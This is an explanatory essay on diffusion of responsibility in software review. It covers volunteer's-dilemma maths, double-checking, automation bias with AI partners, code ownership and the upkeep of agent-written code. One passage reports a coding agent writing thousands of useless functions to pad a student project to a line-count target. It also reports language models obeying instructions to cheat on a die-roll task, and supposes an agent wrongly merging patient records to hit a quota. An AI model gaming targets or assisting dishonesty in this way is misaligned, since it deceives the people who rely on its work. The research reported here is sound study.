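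An engineer does best to read the change if no one else will, and to leave it alone otherwise. So suppose that everyone has the same probability *q* of not acting. A person who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. A person who does not act gets *b* only if at least one of the other *n* − 1 people acts, so their average payoff is *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)).

If one of these were larger, everyone would switch to it. The probability is therefore stable only when they are equal:

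*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), which gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).

Each person then acts with probability 1 − (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)). The probability that nobody acts is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). The table below shows the results when *c* is a tenth of *b*.

| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
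| 3 | 68% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

The chance that nobody acts rises with every person added, but never exceeds *c*/*b*, which is 10% here. Groups of any size therefore seldom neglect a task that takes little effort relative to its benefit, but they can often neglect a more demanding one. If reading the change properly took effort equal to half its benefit, five engineers would all leave it alone about 42% of the time. Adding people does not make anyone better off, because each person's expected payoff stays at *b* − *c*, which is what someone who always volunteers gets.

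*Let George Do It* notes that this is the game's only equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike. In some others, one particular person always acts and the rest never do. The task then always gets done and only one person puts in the effort, but the group needs a way to choose that person. Meta has tried this with its own code reviewers.

People do not follow the formula closely. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had laboratory participants play the game once, in groups of 3 to about 100. In most conditions they volunteered more often than the equilibrium predicts, and the rate did not fall steadily as groups grew. A higher cost of volunteering discouraged them only in the smallest groups.

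Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, tested the game in a German online labour market. More than 2,000 workers were paid €0.90 each to rate 30 comments from an internet forum, partly for hate speech. Each then learned that their team needed one volunteer to rate 30 more, and that every member would get another €0.90 if anyone volunteered. Between 51% and 55% volunteered (roughly 150 people in a team of 300), with no significant difference between teams of 3, 30 and 300.

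About 93% of the workers could recall the team size afterwards, so they had not overlooked it. Workers also responded to incentives. In additional treatments, they volunteered more when the bonus depended on them alone and less when there was no bonus. But those who thought a teammate would probably volunteer were more likely to do so themselves, the opposite of what game theory predicts. Hillenbrand and colleagues suspect that people did not want to look selfish, to themselves or to the employer.

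The purpose of the work also mattered. The ratings were for real research on hate speech, but when Hillenbrand and colleagues told another set of workers that volunteering had no importance beyond the money, team size did affect the decision. This fits what Karau and Williams found about meaningful tasks. It suggests that engineers who see the point of a review may do it regardless of how many others could, and that the dilemma is more likely to affect reviews that feel like a formality. The experiment measured only whether people volunteered, which is only part of doing a task well.

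### Does a second checker help?

Many organisations respond to mistakes by adding another check. The usual argument is that if two checkers work independently and each misses 20% of errors, together they miss only 20% of 20%, or 4%.

This assumes neither of them changes how they work. Suppose each relaxes a little because of the other and misses 45%. Together they miss 45% of 45%, or about 20%, which is about as much as one checker would miss working alone.

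The earlier experiments give two rough comparisons for whether people relax that much. A checker who goes from catching 80% of errors to catching 55% is performing at about 69% of the original level. Students who believed they had one partner shouted at 82% of their solo level. If checkers slackened by that amount, each would miss about 34% of errors and the two together would miss about 12%. A second checker would still help, but much less than multiplying their solo miss rates would suggest. In the seizure experiment, the share who reported in time fell from 85% to 62%, or 73% of the solo figure, and the gain from a second listener disappeared.

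It also matters which checker relaxes. If the first still misses only 20% of errors and the second is careless and misses 45%, together they miss 9%, less than half of what the first would miss alone. A careless second check does no harm unless the first person reads less carefully because they expect someone else to catch what they miss.

Independence can fail even if everyone works as hard as before, because some errors are hard for anybody to see. Suppose each checker still misses 20% of errors, but half of those are errors no reader would notice. Two checkers together then miss about 11% instead of 4%, and a hundred would still miss 10%. The pharmacy's defect was close to this kind. It depended on which patients were in the database, so a second or third person reading the same code would have had the same trouble seeing it.

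Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, made a general case against relying on extra checks in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Engineers can add a backup part to a machine without making the other parts work less, but people slacken when they know that others share the task. Sagan gives three reasons why posting more guards at a nuclear site may not make it safer. The first is shirking, as in the experiments above. The second is that the additional guards may cause the failure. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a thief's accomplice, a force of ten has nearly a 10% chance of including one. The third is that managers who feel well protected may take greater risks. A software company could do the same by letting its engineers submit larger changes once every change has two reviewers.

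Dietlind Cymek, who has since run similar experiments with robot partners, tested whether people try less when they share the job of supervising a machine. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a second person sharing the monitoring. Those who shared it checked the automation less and detected fewer of its failures, and each pair together did no better than one person working alone. This task resembles code review more than shouting does, because participants were looking for rare, easily overlooked faults. But this was a single laboratory study, and its participants had much less at stake than a hospital or pharmacy does.

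Hospitals have the longest practical experience with shared checking. Many require a second nurse to check the drug, the dose and the patient before the first nurse gives certain medicines. A 1992 trial by Kruse and colleagues found 2.98 errors per thousand medicines when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did, a reduction of a little under a third. If the second nurse had independently caught 80% of the errors the first nurse missed, the rate would have fallen to about 0.6.

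In a later review, *Double checking the administration of medicines* (2012), Alsulami and colleagues judged the evidence too weak to support or reject the practice. Koyama and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), after finding only a few good studies. The reviews don't show that double-checking is useless, but they do show that hospitals widely adopted a labor-intensive routine without knowing how much it achieves.

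Westbrook and colleagues (2021) may have found part of the explanation by watching nurses on children's wards. The nurses nearly always did a second check when the rules required one, but hardly ever did it independently. Usually one nurse led the other towards the expected answer, for example by stating the dose and asking her to confirm it. Medicines checked in this "primed" way had no fewer errors than those checked by one nurse alone. Errors were less common when nurses chose to do a second check that the rules did not require. This does not prove that voluntary checks work better, because the nurses may have picked cases where they had a particular doubt, or may have been more careful in general.

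The colleague at the pharmacy company did a primed check too, since he knew before he opened the diff what the code was supposed to do and that an agent had found nothing wrong with it. To check it independently, he would have had to work out for himself when two records belong to the same patient before comparing his answer with the code.

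## Does an AI partner reduce people's effort and sense of ownership?

In the pharmacy case, a coding agent had reviewed the change before the colleague opened it. The usual explanations for why people put less effort into a shared task are that another person might do the job instead or take some of the blame. An agent cannot take blame, but its work may still make a person's own effort seem unnecessary.

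An AI partner could change how hard people work or how much they feel the result is theirs. Each effect needs its own evidence. The earliest relevant experiments measured how hard people worked alongside machines much simpler than today's agents.

### A robot that inspects first

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to find scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in blurred pictures of circuit boards. Students moved a small clear window across each picture with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each board they uncovered and how long they took. About half the students worked alone. The experimenters told the rest that a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and showed them its red marks. The robot's inspection was staged. The marks were correct on the first 240 boards, but five defects on the last 80 had no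 mark.

Students working alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average, and students working with the robot found 3.30. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each board, spent about the same time on it, and said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working with the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. They compare this to a study in which most airline pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

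The experiment was small, and the difference was about one defect per person. But if code reviewers behave the same way, a company could not detect the problem by logging how long they spend on a diff or how far they scroll.

### Social loafing or automation bias?

The people working with the robot may have tried less because they were sharing the job, which would be social loafing, or they may have trusted its marks, which would be automation bias. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, instead of checking for oneself. It doesn't require a shared task, so an engineer who works alone and expects all the blame may still trust a clean report from a scanner. A reviewer may loaf because a colleague is also reviewing, without having seen any of the colleague's comments.

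*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how language models use the results of security scanners, summarises two kinds of error that automation bias causes in people. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. The engineer would have made an error of commission if the pharmacy's reviewing agent had told her to delete a necessary safeguard and she had done so. Her colleague made an error of omission if he approved the change because the agent had found nothing wrong.

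The circuit-board experiment cannot separate loafing from automation bias, because only the students with a robot partner saw defects marked. Those students also had less practice at finding defects. For three quarters of the session the robot had marked every defect, leaving them nothing new to find, while the students working alone had found dozens. People searching for targets such as weapons in luggage tend to miss more of them when the targets are rare.

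*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) came closer to separating the causes, though it studied pairs of people. In each of two experiments, about 60 participants searched images resembling mammograms, either alone or one after the other in pairs. When the second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks, Cymek found no loafing, and people in pairs searched for longer than people working alone. When the second inspectors could see the marks, they spent less time searching than the first inspectors did, but they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms.

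So knowing about a partner did not by itself reduce effort in this task. But visible marks also show how good the partner is, which can encourage loafing. Testing the same question with a machine would take four groups:

| | The person shares responsibility with the machine | The person alone is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's findings visible | Loafing and automation bias are both possible | Automation bias is possible |
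| Machine's findings hidden | Loafing is possible | Neither is possible |

A software team could apply part of this design to daily work by hiding the agent's report until the reviewer has written down their own findings. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's answer when they have to decide before seeing it.

Automation bias also depends on how much work it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions, some of which were wrong. They were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. In most code review, too, objecting takes more work than approving. The colleague could approve the pharmacy change with one click, but to object he would have had to explain what was wrong with the matching rule.

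### Better advice, less reading

People may also work less because checking is no longer worth their time. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models this and tests the model on professional recruiters.

In a simplified version of the model, a recruiter receives advice that is correct with probability *p*. A correct decision is worth 1 to her. She can follow the advice, which costs nothing, or study the application herself, which costs *C* and always gives the right answer. Following the advice is worth *p* and studying the application is worth 1 − *C*, so she studies it only if

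1 − *p* > *C*.

Suppose *C* is 0.2. If the advice is right 75% of the time, the recruiter studies every application and always decides correctly. If it is right 85% of the time, she follows it and is wrong in 15% of cases. The better advice raises her payoff from 0.8 to 0.85, but her employer gets worse decisions. In the full model, the machine gives each candidate a graded score, and the recruiter studies only the candidates whose scores leave enough doubt.

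In Dell'Acqua's experiment, 181 recruiters each judged 44 applications for a software job. They had to pick candidates with strong mathematical ability, which he could verify because the applications came from people who had taken an international test of adult skills. Some recruiters got no advice. Others got advice from one of three algorithms, which were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was. These algorithms predicted a single test result and could not write or discuss anything. The recruiters were paid their normal hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

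Recruiters with the 85% algorithm spent less time on each application and followed the advice more often than those with the 75% algorithm. They were also less accurate on a scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant for the decisions alone.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this harmed anyone's hiring. He estimates from the paper's results that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without advice, 75.4% with the weaker algorithm and 74.4% with the stronger one. The stronger algorithm alone would have been right 85% of the time, so its users would have done better by following it more often. The model assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort always gets the right answer, but these recruiters were often wrong.

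Collins also points out that the instructions described one algorithm as performing "very well" and the other "well", so the wording may have affected recruiters more than the accuracy figures did. He trusts the results on time and effort more than those on accuracy.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that better advice reduces effort, but it gives little reason to think that worse advice leads to better decisions. Whether the lost effort matters depends on what the person could have added. A reviewer who only repeats checks the agent already does well may add very little. At the pharmacy, the agent's tests did not cover whether two patients could share a name and a birthday, so the reviewer needed to ask.

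### When the partner does part of the work

Some AI partners act on the task instead of giving advice. In an early example, Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023), in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, recruited 400 crowd workers to search for the best setting of two dials, with a bonus for good results. Each worker did two rounds alone, then two more in which a simple search program controlled one dial. Some workers relied on the program too much and got worse results, especially those whose scores appeared as losses instead of gains. Everyone worked alone first, so differences between the solo and assisted rounds could come from practice or boredom. But the study assigned the gain and loss versions at random, so the difference between those groups is good evidence that the way a task is presented affects how people work with a machine.

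In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) studied an AI partner much closer to current agents. They assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Like a human partner, the agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit the finished advertisement.

People working with the agent made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and delegated 17% more of the work. They also sent 56% more messages and produced 50% more advertisements per person. Raters preferred their text but thought their images were worse. People had partly replaced editing with giving instructions, so the drop in edits doesn't by itself show that they were loafing. Counting edits is a poor measure of effort when a partner can carry out instructions, as is counting the lines a person typed in software.

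Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, measured effort more directly. They analysed 55 computer science students who had solved three short programming problems with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% and took about 16 minutes on average, while the search group scored 69% and took 24. As the problems got harder, the ChatGPT group reported a smaller rise in mental effort than the search group.

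The ChatGPT group got a better result with less effort, but did worse when the students answered questions about their work without access to the code. Immediately after the task, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%, and the gap was about the same two days later. In the ChatGPT group, 48% could accurately recall a line of the code they had just submitted, compared with 85% of the search group. The experiment can't show whether the ChatGPT group remembered less because they thought less or because they spent less time on the problems. Either way, they would have been less able to explain the code to someone investigating a failure.

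### Whose code is it?

The same students said what percentage of the submitted code they considered their own. The average was 44.6% with ChatGPT and 80.8% with web search. Their average score on a standard questionnaire about feelings of ownership was also lower with ChatGPT, at 2.92 out of 5 compared with 4.30 with web search.

A lower percentage may be accurate if ChatGPT wrote much of the code. The average also combines students who worked in two different ways. Bergh and colleagues observed that 15 of the 29 students with ChatGPT pasted in the instructions and accepted the solution, while 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it.

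In *Whose Code Is It?*, Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) had developers work with AI assistants that offered minimal help, made substantial suggestions or generated complete code. The developers' feeling that the code belonged to them fell with each increase in help. They identified with the code about as much when the assistant made substantial suggestions as when it offered minimal help, but much less when it wrote everything. They felt less responsible at both higher levels of help than at the lowest, though they always felt some responsibility.

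The developers' willingness to accept accountability for production systems, the software that real users depend on, held steady across all three levels, as did their willingness to describe openly how they had made the code. They apparently saw accountability as part of the job, whoever had written the code. That is encouraging, but they were only stating what they would accept, and no real failure tested it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) used imagined loan decisions to examine a separate question, how people divide responsibility after a bad result.

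People may also accept responsibility for code they cannot fix. Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, surveyed 33 students who had spent a week building applications in pairs with coding agents. The typical student claimed half of the ideas but only 20% of the code, and had read 30% of the generated code before saving it to the repository. Seventeen students felt responsible for defects in the code, but six of them said they could not modify it without the agent.

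Students who had read more of the code tended to feel more ownership of it. Reading may create a sense of ownership, or students who already cared about the project may have read more. In 10 of the 14 pairs that Pinto and colleagues could compare, the student who had made more of the commits felt more ownership of the code. But these more active students did not report knowing the code significantly better than their partners did. A manager who asks "Do you feel this is yours?" may therefore learn little about whether the person understands it. All the students surveyed used agents, so the survey cannot show how they would have felt without them.

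### A human partner who can see the AI

*Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether another person's presence makes people use AI more carefully. Ten pairs of computer science students who already knew each other solved programming problems in three ways: working alone with an AI assistant, working together with a private assistant each, and working together with one assistant whose conversation both could see. The assistant mostly gave hints and avoided revealing full solutions too early.

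| | Alone with AI | Two people, private AIs | Two people, shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility to understand suggestions before using them (out of 7) | 2.80 | 2.60 | 6.05 |
| Estimated share of code that the AI wrote | 23.1% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Average subtasks completed (out of 3) | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

With the shared assistant, students felt much more responsible for understanding its suggestions. Some said they did not want their partner to see them copying code without trying to understand it. But they used just as little AI code with private assistants, even though they felt no more responsible than when they worked alone, so feeling watched cannot fully explain the drop in AI code use. A partner also supplies ideas and conversation, which may give students less reason to ask an AI for code.

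The estimates are imprecise, and the true share of AI code for students working alone could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 67%. Having a partner did not always help. One pair hardly talked and took 56% of their final code from the AI, which one of them attributed to habit. Daryanto and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of subtasks completed, so they have no evidence that the more careful students got less done.

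In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed 18 pairs in spoken discussions on video calls with an AI agent, and found a similar advantage to shared AI, along with a drawback. The pairs evaluated the agent's contributions more critically when it took part in the shared conversation than when each person consulted it in a private room. In private, people used it to support their own side and tended not to notice when it was persuading them. But in the shared conversation, politeness led people to engage with the agent, which gave it more chances to influence them.

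Pull requests usually don't show these exchanges. At the pharmacy, the colleague saw the finished code but not the engineer's conversation with the agent, so the engineer had no reason to worry about how he would judge that conversation.

### Delegating and cheating

A person who feels less connected to a result may also be more willing to cheat to get it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using tasks in which people could earn more by lying, such as reporting a higher die roll than they had seen. Most people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. They cheated more when they delegated the reporting to a machine, especially if they could set a broad goal such as maximising profit without telling it to lie. When people explicitly gave instructions to cheat, language models were far more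 likely than human agents to obey.

A vague goal can thus get someone a dishonest result without their asking for it. The pharmacy manager who wanted half as many duplicates by the end of the quarter had no dishonest intention, but an agent given only that target could meet it by merging records that it should have left separate.

The students in Pinto's course had a target like this, since their applications had to contain at least 100,000 lines of code. Only three of the 18 teams reached it, and all three did so with generated code that their applications never used. In one team, a student asked the agent how to get to 100,000 lines. It suggested generating code automatically, then wrote thousands of useless functions. In another, the agent warned that such padding would be deceptive, but the team added it anyway. That team also rewrote its repository's history to make it look as if its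 specifications had come before the code. Students could have cheated without an agent, but it would have taken much more work. Pinto and colleagues found the padding by examining the code and the records that the course required students to keep, and they found the rewritten history through GitHub's activity log.

### From students and crowd workers to professionals

Many experiments on automation bias may exaggerate how strongly it affects people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found the bias with four that did not. Many of the nine had crowd workers do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias had experts do tasks that matched their own work, and the bias was much weaker in other studies with such experts. The survey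 suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's recommendations.

Professional developers usually have some incentive to put in effort, but not always a strong one. Crowd workers often earn more by finishing quickly, and a reviewer with a long queue of pull requests may be under similar pressure. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study were experienced professionals with a bonus at stake, and they still spent less time on each application when the AI's advice was better. But they would never have to work with the people they selected, whereas a developer may have to repair the code.

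The findings about understanding are harder to apply to professionals, because students have less skill to begin with. Only 36% of the students Pinto surveyed believed they could judge whether generated code was correct, and 55% did not think they could debug an error without help. An experienced engineer who had read just as little of the code might still be able to explain or repair it.

The findings about felt ownership probably carry over better, since Seo's developers and Bergh's students both felt less ownership when AI did more of the work. The benefit of a visible partner is less certain outside the classroom, because Daryanto's students were friends or classmates working together on a recorded call, while developers often use an agent privately and send the result to someone who reviews it later.

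Laboratory studies could also understate the loss of attention. Cymek and colleagues note that participants who think researchers are observing them may try harder than they would at work. The circuit-board session lasted about 90 minutes, and the robot's marks were reliable for only part of that time before it missed a defect. A developer, by contrast, may use the same agent for months and see it get most things right.

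## Does software with a clear owner have fewer defects?

The experiments on shared effort lasted minutes or hours, and few participants had to deal with the results of their work afterward. Software repositories hold years of real work, and researchers have used them to compare code that has one main author with code that many people have each changed a little. If people take less care as more of them share a task, the code with many contributors should have more defects.

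### Measuring ownership

Software research has no settled definition of ownership; *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (Koana, Le and colleagues, 2024) found 28. In everyday use, the owner of a piece of code is the person or team with the duty to look after it, whoever wrote it. Most studies instead infer ownership from a file's history, and *Code Ownership* (Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn, 2024) describes the two usual ways of doing so.

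The commit-based measure of a developer's ownership is

commits the developer made to the file / all commits to the file.

The line-based measure is

lines the developer was the last to change / all lines in the file.

The person with the largest share counts as the owner. Many studies call anyone with less than about 5% a minor contributor and everyone else a major one.

The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose an engineer at the pharmacy company adds a 900-line file in one commit, and a colleague then corrects nine of its lines, one commit at a time. The colleague has made 90% of the commits, but the engineer still owns 99% of the lines.

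Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn compared the measures on 25 releases of seven open-source systems. In five of the seven, the typical file had no developer who appeared under both measures, and even in the best case the overlap was only 40%. One reason is that the commit-based measure counted only work on the release being studied, and many files had not changed in that period. The commit-based measure was more closely associated with defects, but Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn recommend the line-based one for accountability, such as establishing who wrote a passage. Neither measure shows who had a duty to look after the file, and under the line-based one, an engineer who left the company years ago can still own most of its lines.

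### Components with many minor contributors

*Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011), the best-known study of ownership and defects, examined Windows Vista and Windows 7. It compared binaries, which are compiled files such as programs or shared libraries. Binaries with many minor contributors had more faults before release and more failures after it. Binaries whose top contributor had made a larger share of the commits had fewer failures, though this relationship was weaker.

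A large component has more places for defects, and more people have reason to change it, so size alone could produce this pattern. Bird and colleagues therefore controlled for each binary's size, complexity and churn (how much of its code had changed). Binaries with more minor contributors still had more failures. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues note that the number of minor contributors also correlated more strongly with failures than any of those three measures did.

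Managers cannot easily act on a finding about binaries, because splitting a binary to give each part a clear owner could damage the system's design. In *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015) repeated the study on files and directories, which are smaller units, in several Microsoft products and also found that ownership was correlated with quality.

The results outside Microsoft are weaker. Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, the team behind the Windows study, had earlier found the relationship in the Eclipse programming tool and the Firefox browser as well as in Vista, but its strength varied with how each project was developed (*An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, 2010). In 2015 Foucault and colleagues studied seven open-source projects and confirmed that ownership and quality were correlated, but they found that ownership measures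 added little to what other measures of the code already predicted.

Koana and colleagues repeated earlier analyses on nine projects at Brightsquid, a Canadian health-care software company that has changed its rules for assigning work. They found that bugs were significantly correlated with the number of major contributors, but found no strong link with the number of minor contributors or the total number of people who had changed a file.

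The 5% threshold may explain part of this difference. Someone who has made one commit to a file falls below 5% only once the file has more than 20 commits. A file with a dozen commits can't have any minor contributors, even if twelve people made one commit each. The measure may therefore work better for Windows, which has a long history, than for the projects of a company where only 52 developers have ever contributed. This and other explanations for conflicting results are hard to check, because only three of the 79 ownership papers that Koana and colleagues reviewed came with both code and data.

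### Expertise, difficulty or responsibility?

Even a strong correlation does not show that minor contributors feel less responsible, because they may just know less about the code. Bird and colleagues found that a minor contributor to one component was often a major contributor to another that depended on it or that it depended on. Such a person may be a capable engineer who needs to change a neighbouring component but doesn't know it well.

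Rahman and Devanbu (2011), in *Ownership, Experience and Defects*, found more direct evidence for this explanation by examining the lines that developers later changed to fix bugs. These lines were more often the work of one developer than of several. An author's experience with the file also mattered more than general experience. The first finding counts against the simplest version of the diffusion argument, in which code goes wrong because many people have worked on the same few lines. But it does not rule out diffusion among the people who should have checked those lines.

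Another possibility is that difficult components attract more people. Code that calculates sales tax, for instance, may be hard to get right because it covers a dozen countries, and may need changes from staff in each of them for the same reason. A component that keeps breaking may also draw in whoever is free to repair it, in which case the defects would increase the number of contributors rather than result from it. Bird and colleagues could control only for difficulty reflected in size, churn and complexity.

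Zabardast, Gonzalez-Huerta and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Ownership and Contribution Alignment and Code Technical Debt*, explicitly propose diffusion of responsibility as an explanation. They suspected that a team would neglect code it officially owned but outsiders had mostly written. They followed ten components of a large accounting system for three years and compared the owning team's share of the work on each component with the component's technical debt per line. They measured technical debt as the estimated time needed to fix problems that an automatic tool had found.

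At first, four of the ten components had less technical debt when the owning team did more of the work. The company then split the team in two and divided the components between the new teams. After the split, three components had less debt when the owning team did more of the work, as expected, but five had more. These results give the diffusion explanation little support. Zabardast and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone felt responsible.

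It may be impossible to tell from commit and review records whether defects are prevented by developers' knowledge of the code or by their sense of responsibility for it. *A Mosaic of Perspectives* (2025) describes research in which developers felt more strongly that code belonged to their team when they understood the system and had contributed to it. Someone with many commits to a file probably knows it better and cares more about it, and a commit count cannot show which of these prevents defects. Reviewing code has the same two effects. Zabardast and colleagues cite a study in which at least two thirds of the people who contributed to a module had only reviewed other people's changes. Defects were more common where developers had neither written nor reviewed much of the code, perhaps because they didn't know it or didn't regard it as theirs.

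The evidence therefore supports treating the lack of a clear owner as a warning sign, especially in large systems with long histories. It does not show that a company would reduce defects just by naming someone the owner, since that would not give them any knowledge of the code.

### Twenty commits, eleven of them by an agent

Ownership measures assume that the author named on a commit knows something about the change and can answer for it. This assumption fails when the author is a coding agent. For example, a file might have 20 commits: six by developer A, two by B, one by C and 11 by an agent. The agent made five of its commits at A's request, three at B's and three at the request of D, who has never committed to the file.

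| | Credit the agent | Credit whoever made the request | Leave out the agent's commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 55% | 67% |
| B | 10% | 25% | 22% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| D | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Agent | 55% | – | – |

If researchers credit the agent, it becomes the owner with 55% of the commits, although it cannot have a duty to maintain the code, and D does not appear. If they credit the people who requested the changes, A becomes the owner with the same 55%, and D is credited with three of the changes. Leaving out the agent's commits makes A look even more dominant and omits D again.

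Crediting requests is the best rule for deciding whom to question, but it is a poor guide to who knows the code. A may have read all of the agent's code or none of it. If A read none of it, A's knowledge of the file comes from only six of the eleven commits.

The agent's commits can also change how people who never use it are classified. C is exactly at the 5% threshold. If the agent makes one more commit, C's share falls to 1 in 21, or 4.8%, and C becomes a minor contributor. In a project where agents make many small commits, the number of minor contributors could rise even though nobody's knowledge or conduct had changed.

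In practice, the choice of rule often depends on the tool. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues point out that OpenAI's Codex commits under the developer's own login and that fewer than 2% of its commits carry any marker of the agent. Another agent, Devin, uses its own account. Two teams could give identical instructions and get identical code, yet the log would list the developers as authors in one team and the agent in the other. The Codex log shows whom to question but usually not that an agent may have written the code, while the Devin log shows that an agent wrote it but may not show who asked for it.

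### Who looks after agent code?

Who wrote the code matters less if a person maintains it later. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, followed 508 files that agents had created in 100 popular open-source projects. People made 83.2% of the 1,543 later commits to those files, compared with 93% of later commits to a matching set of files that people had created.

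Takerngsaksiri and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They looked for pull requests that repaired a specific fault in a change merged up to 30 days earlier. Two people labelled a sample of possible fixes, and a language model whose labels agreed well with theirs did the rest. The agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of the 263 verified fixes to agents' changes, and people opened 27.4%.

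Both findings can be true because fixing faults is only a small part of maintaining code. In Sawada and colleagues' sample, bug fixes made up 11.7% of the later commits to agent-created files, and new features were the most common kind of change. If agents made 70% of the fixes and did nothing else, they would account for about 8% of all later commits. The studies also covered different tools. Sawada and colleagues left out Codex because its commits do not identify it, whereas nearly half of the verified fixes in the other study corrected changes made by Codex.

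Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, studied 215 projects and found that people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agent-written code. When an agent modified such code, it had nearly always written the code itself. In 14 of 20 cases where Devin changed its own code, it was continuing the original task or moving on to the next in a series of similar ones, which is not really upkeep.

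"The same agent" means the same product, so if one developer's Copilot fixed a fault that another developer's Copilot had introduced, this would count as the agent fixing its own work. Earlier research that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite found that individual programmers fix about half of their own defects. The 69.6% figure does not show that agents do better, because it covers everyone who uses the product.

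The share of maintenance that agents do may be growing. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Agents made nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines, though people still made more than half of the bug fixes. These projects had all used agents for months, so the results may reflect projects where agents are well established more than typical ones. Xia and Miller also counted a commit as an agent's if its message named the agent as co-author, whereas Sawada and colleagues counted only commits from the agents' own accounts.

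None of these studies can show who was looking after the code in the everyday sense. They mostly credit the agent, as in the first column of the table, so a fix credited to Copilot might follow an engineer's careful diagnosis or an automatic instruction that nobody read. Some commits credited to people may be agents' work under a person's login.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also raise a concern about agents that fix their own code. When a programmer leaves a project, the code is often taken over by an experienced colleague who learned about it while the programmer was still there. If an agent has both written and repaired the code, there may be no such colleague when the company stops using that agent.

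### Does agent code need more repair?

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that, in the same period, 3.68% of agents' merged changes needed a verified fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. Agents' changes appear to need more fixes in these data, but the difference is about one or two additional fixes per hundred changes.

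Xia and Miller found a similar difference. Later commits changed agent-written and human-written lines at about the same rate overall, but they corrected agent-written lines at a 49% higher rate. After six months, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. When agents had written more of a project's code, a larger share of people's commits in the following month were corrections, so some of the extra work fell on people who had not used the agents.

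Other studies have had different results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, all in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

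In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) counted how often projects completely reversed a change within 90 days. They reversed 11.5% of people's changes, 14.5% of Devin's and 6.1% of Codex's. None of the five agents needed more follow-up work per changed line than people did. Yet Codex had the highest rate of verified fixes among the same five agents in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. The same product can rank worst or best depending on whether researchers count repairs or reversals.

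The studies disagree partly because they differ in how they decide which later commits are repairs. Researchers often search commit messages for words such as "fix". Rahman and colleagues cite a commit labelled "fix" that changed 128 lines of Devin's code only to match the project's style rules. When they classified commits with language models and corrected for the models' errors, about one in four modifications repaired a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the original code. When they applied Xia and Miller's method to their own data, agent code seemed to need fewer corrections than human code if they relied mainly on keywords and more if they used language models, but neither difference was statistically significant. The labels from Xia and Miller's own classifier closely matched a human check of 100 commits, so they may be more accurate than those from simple keyword matching.

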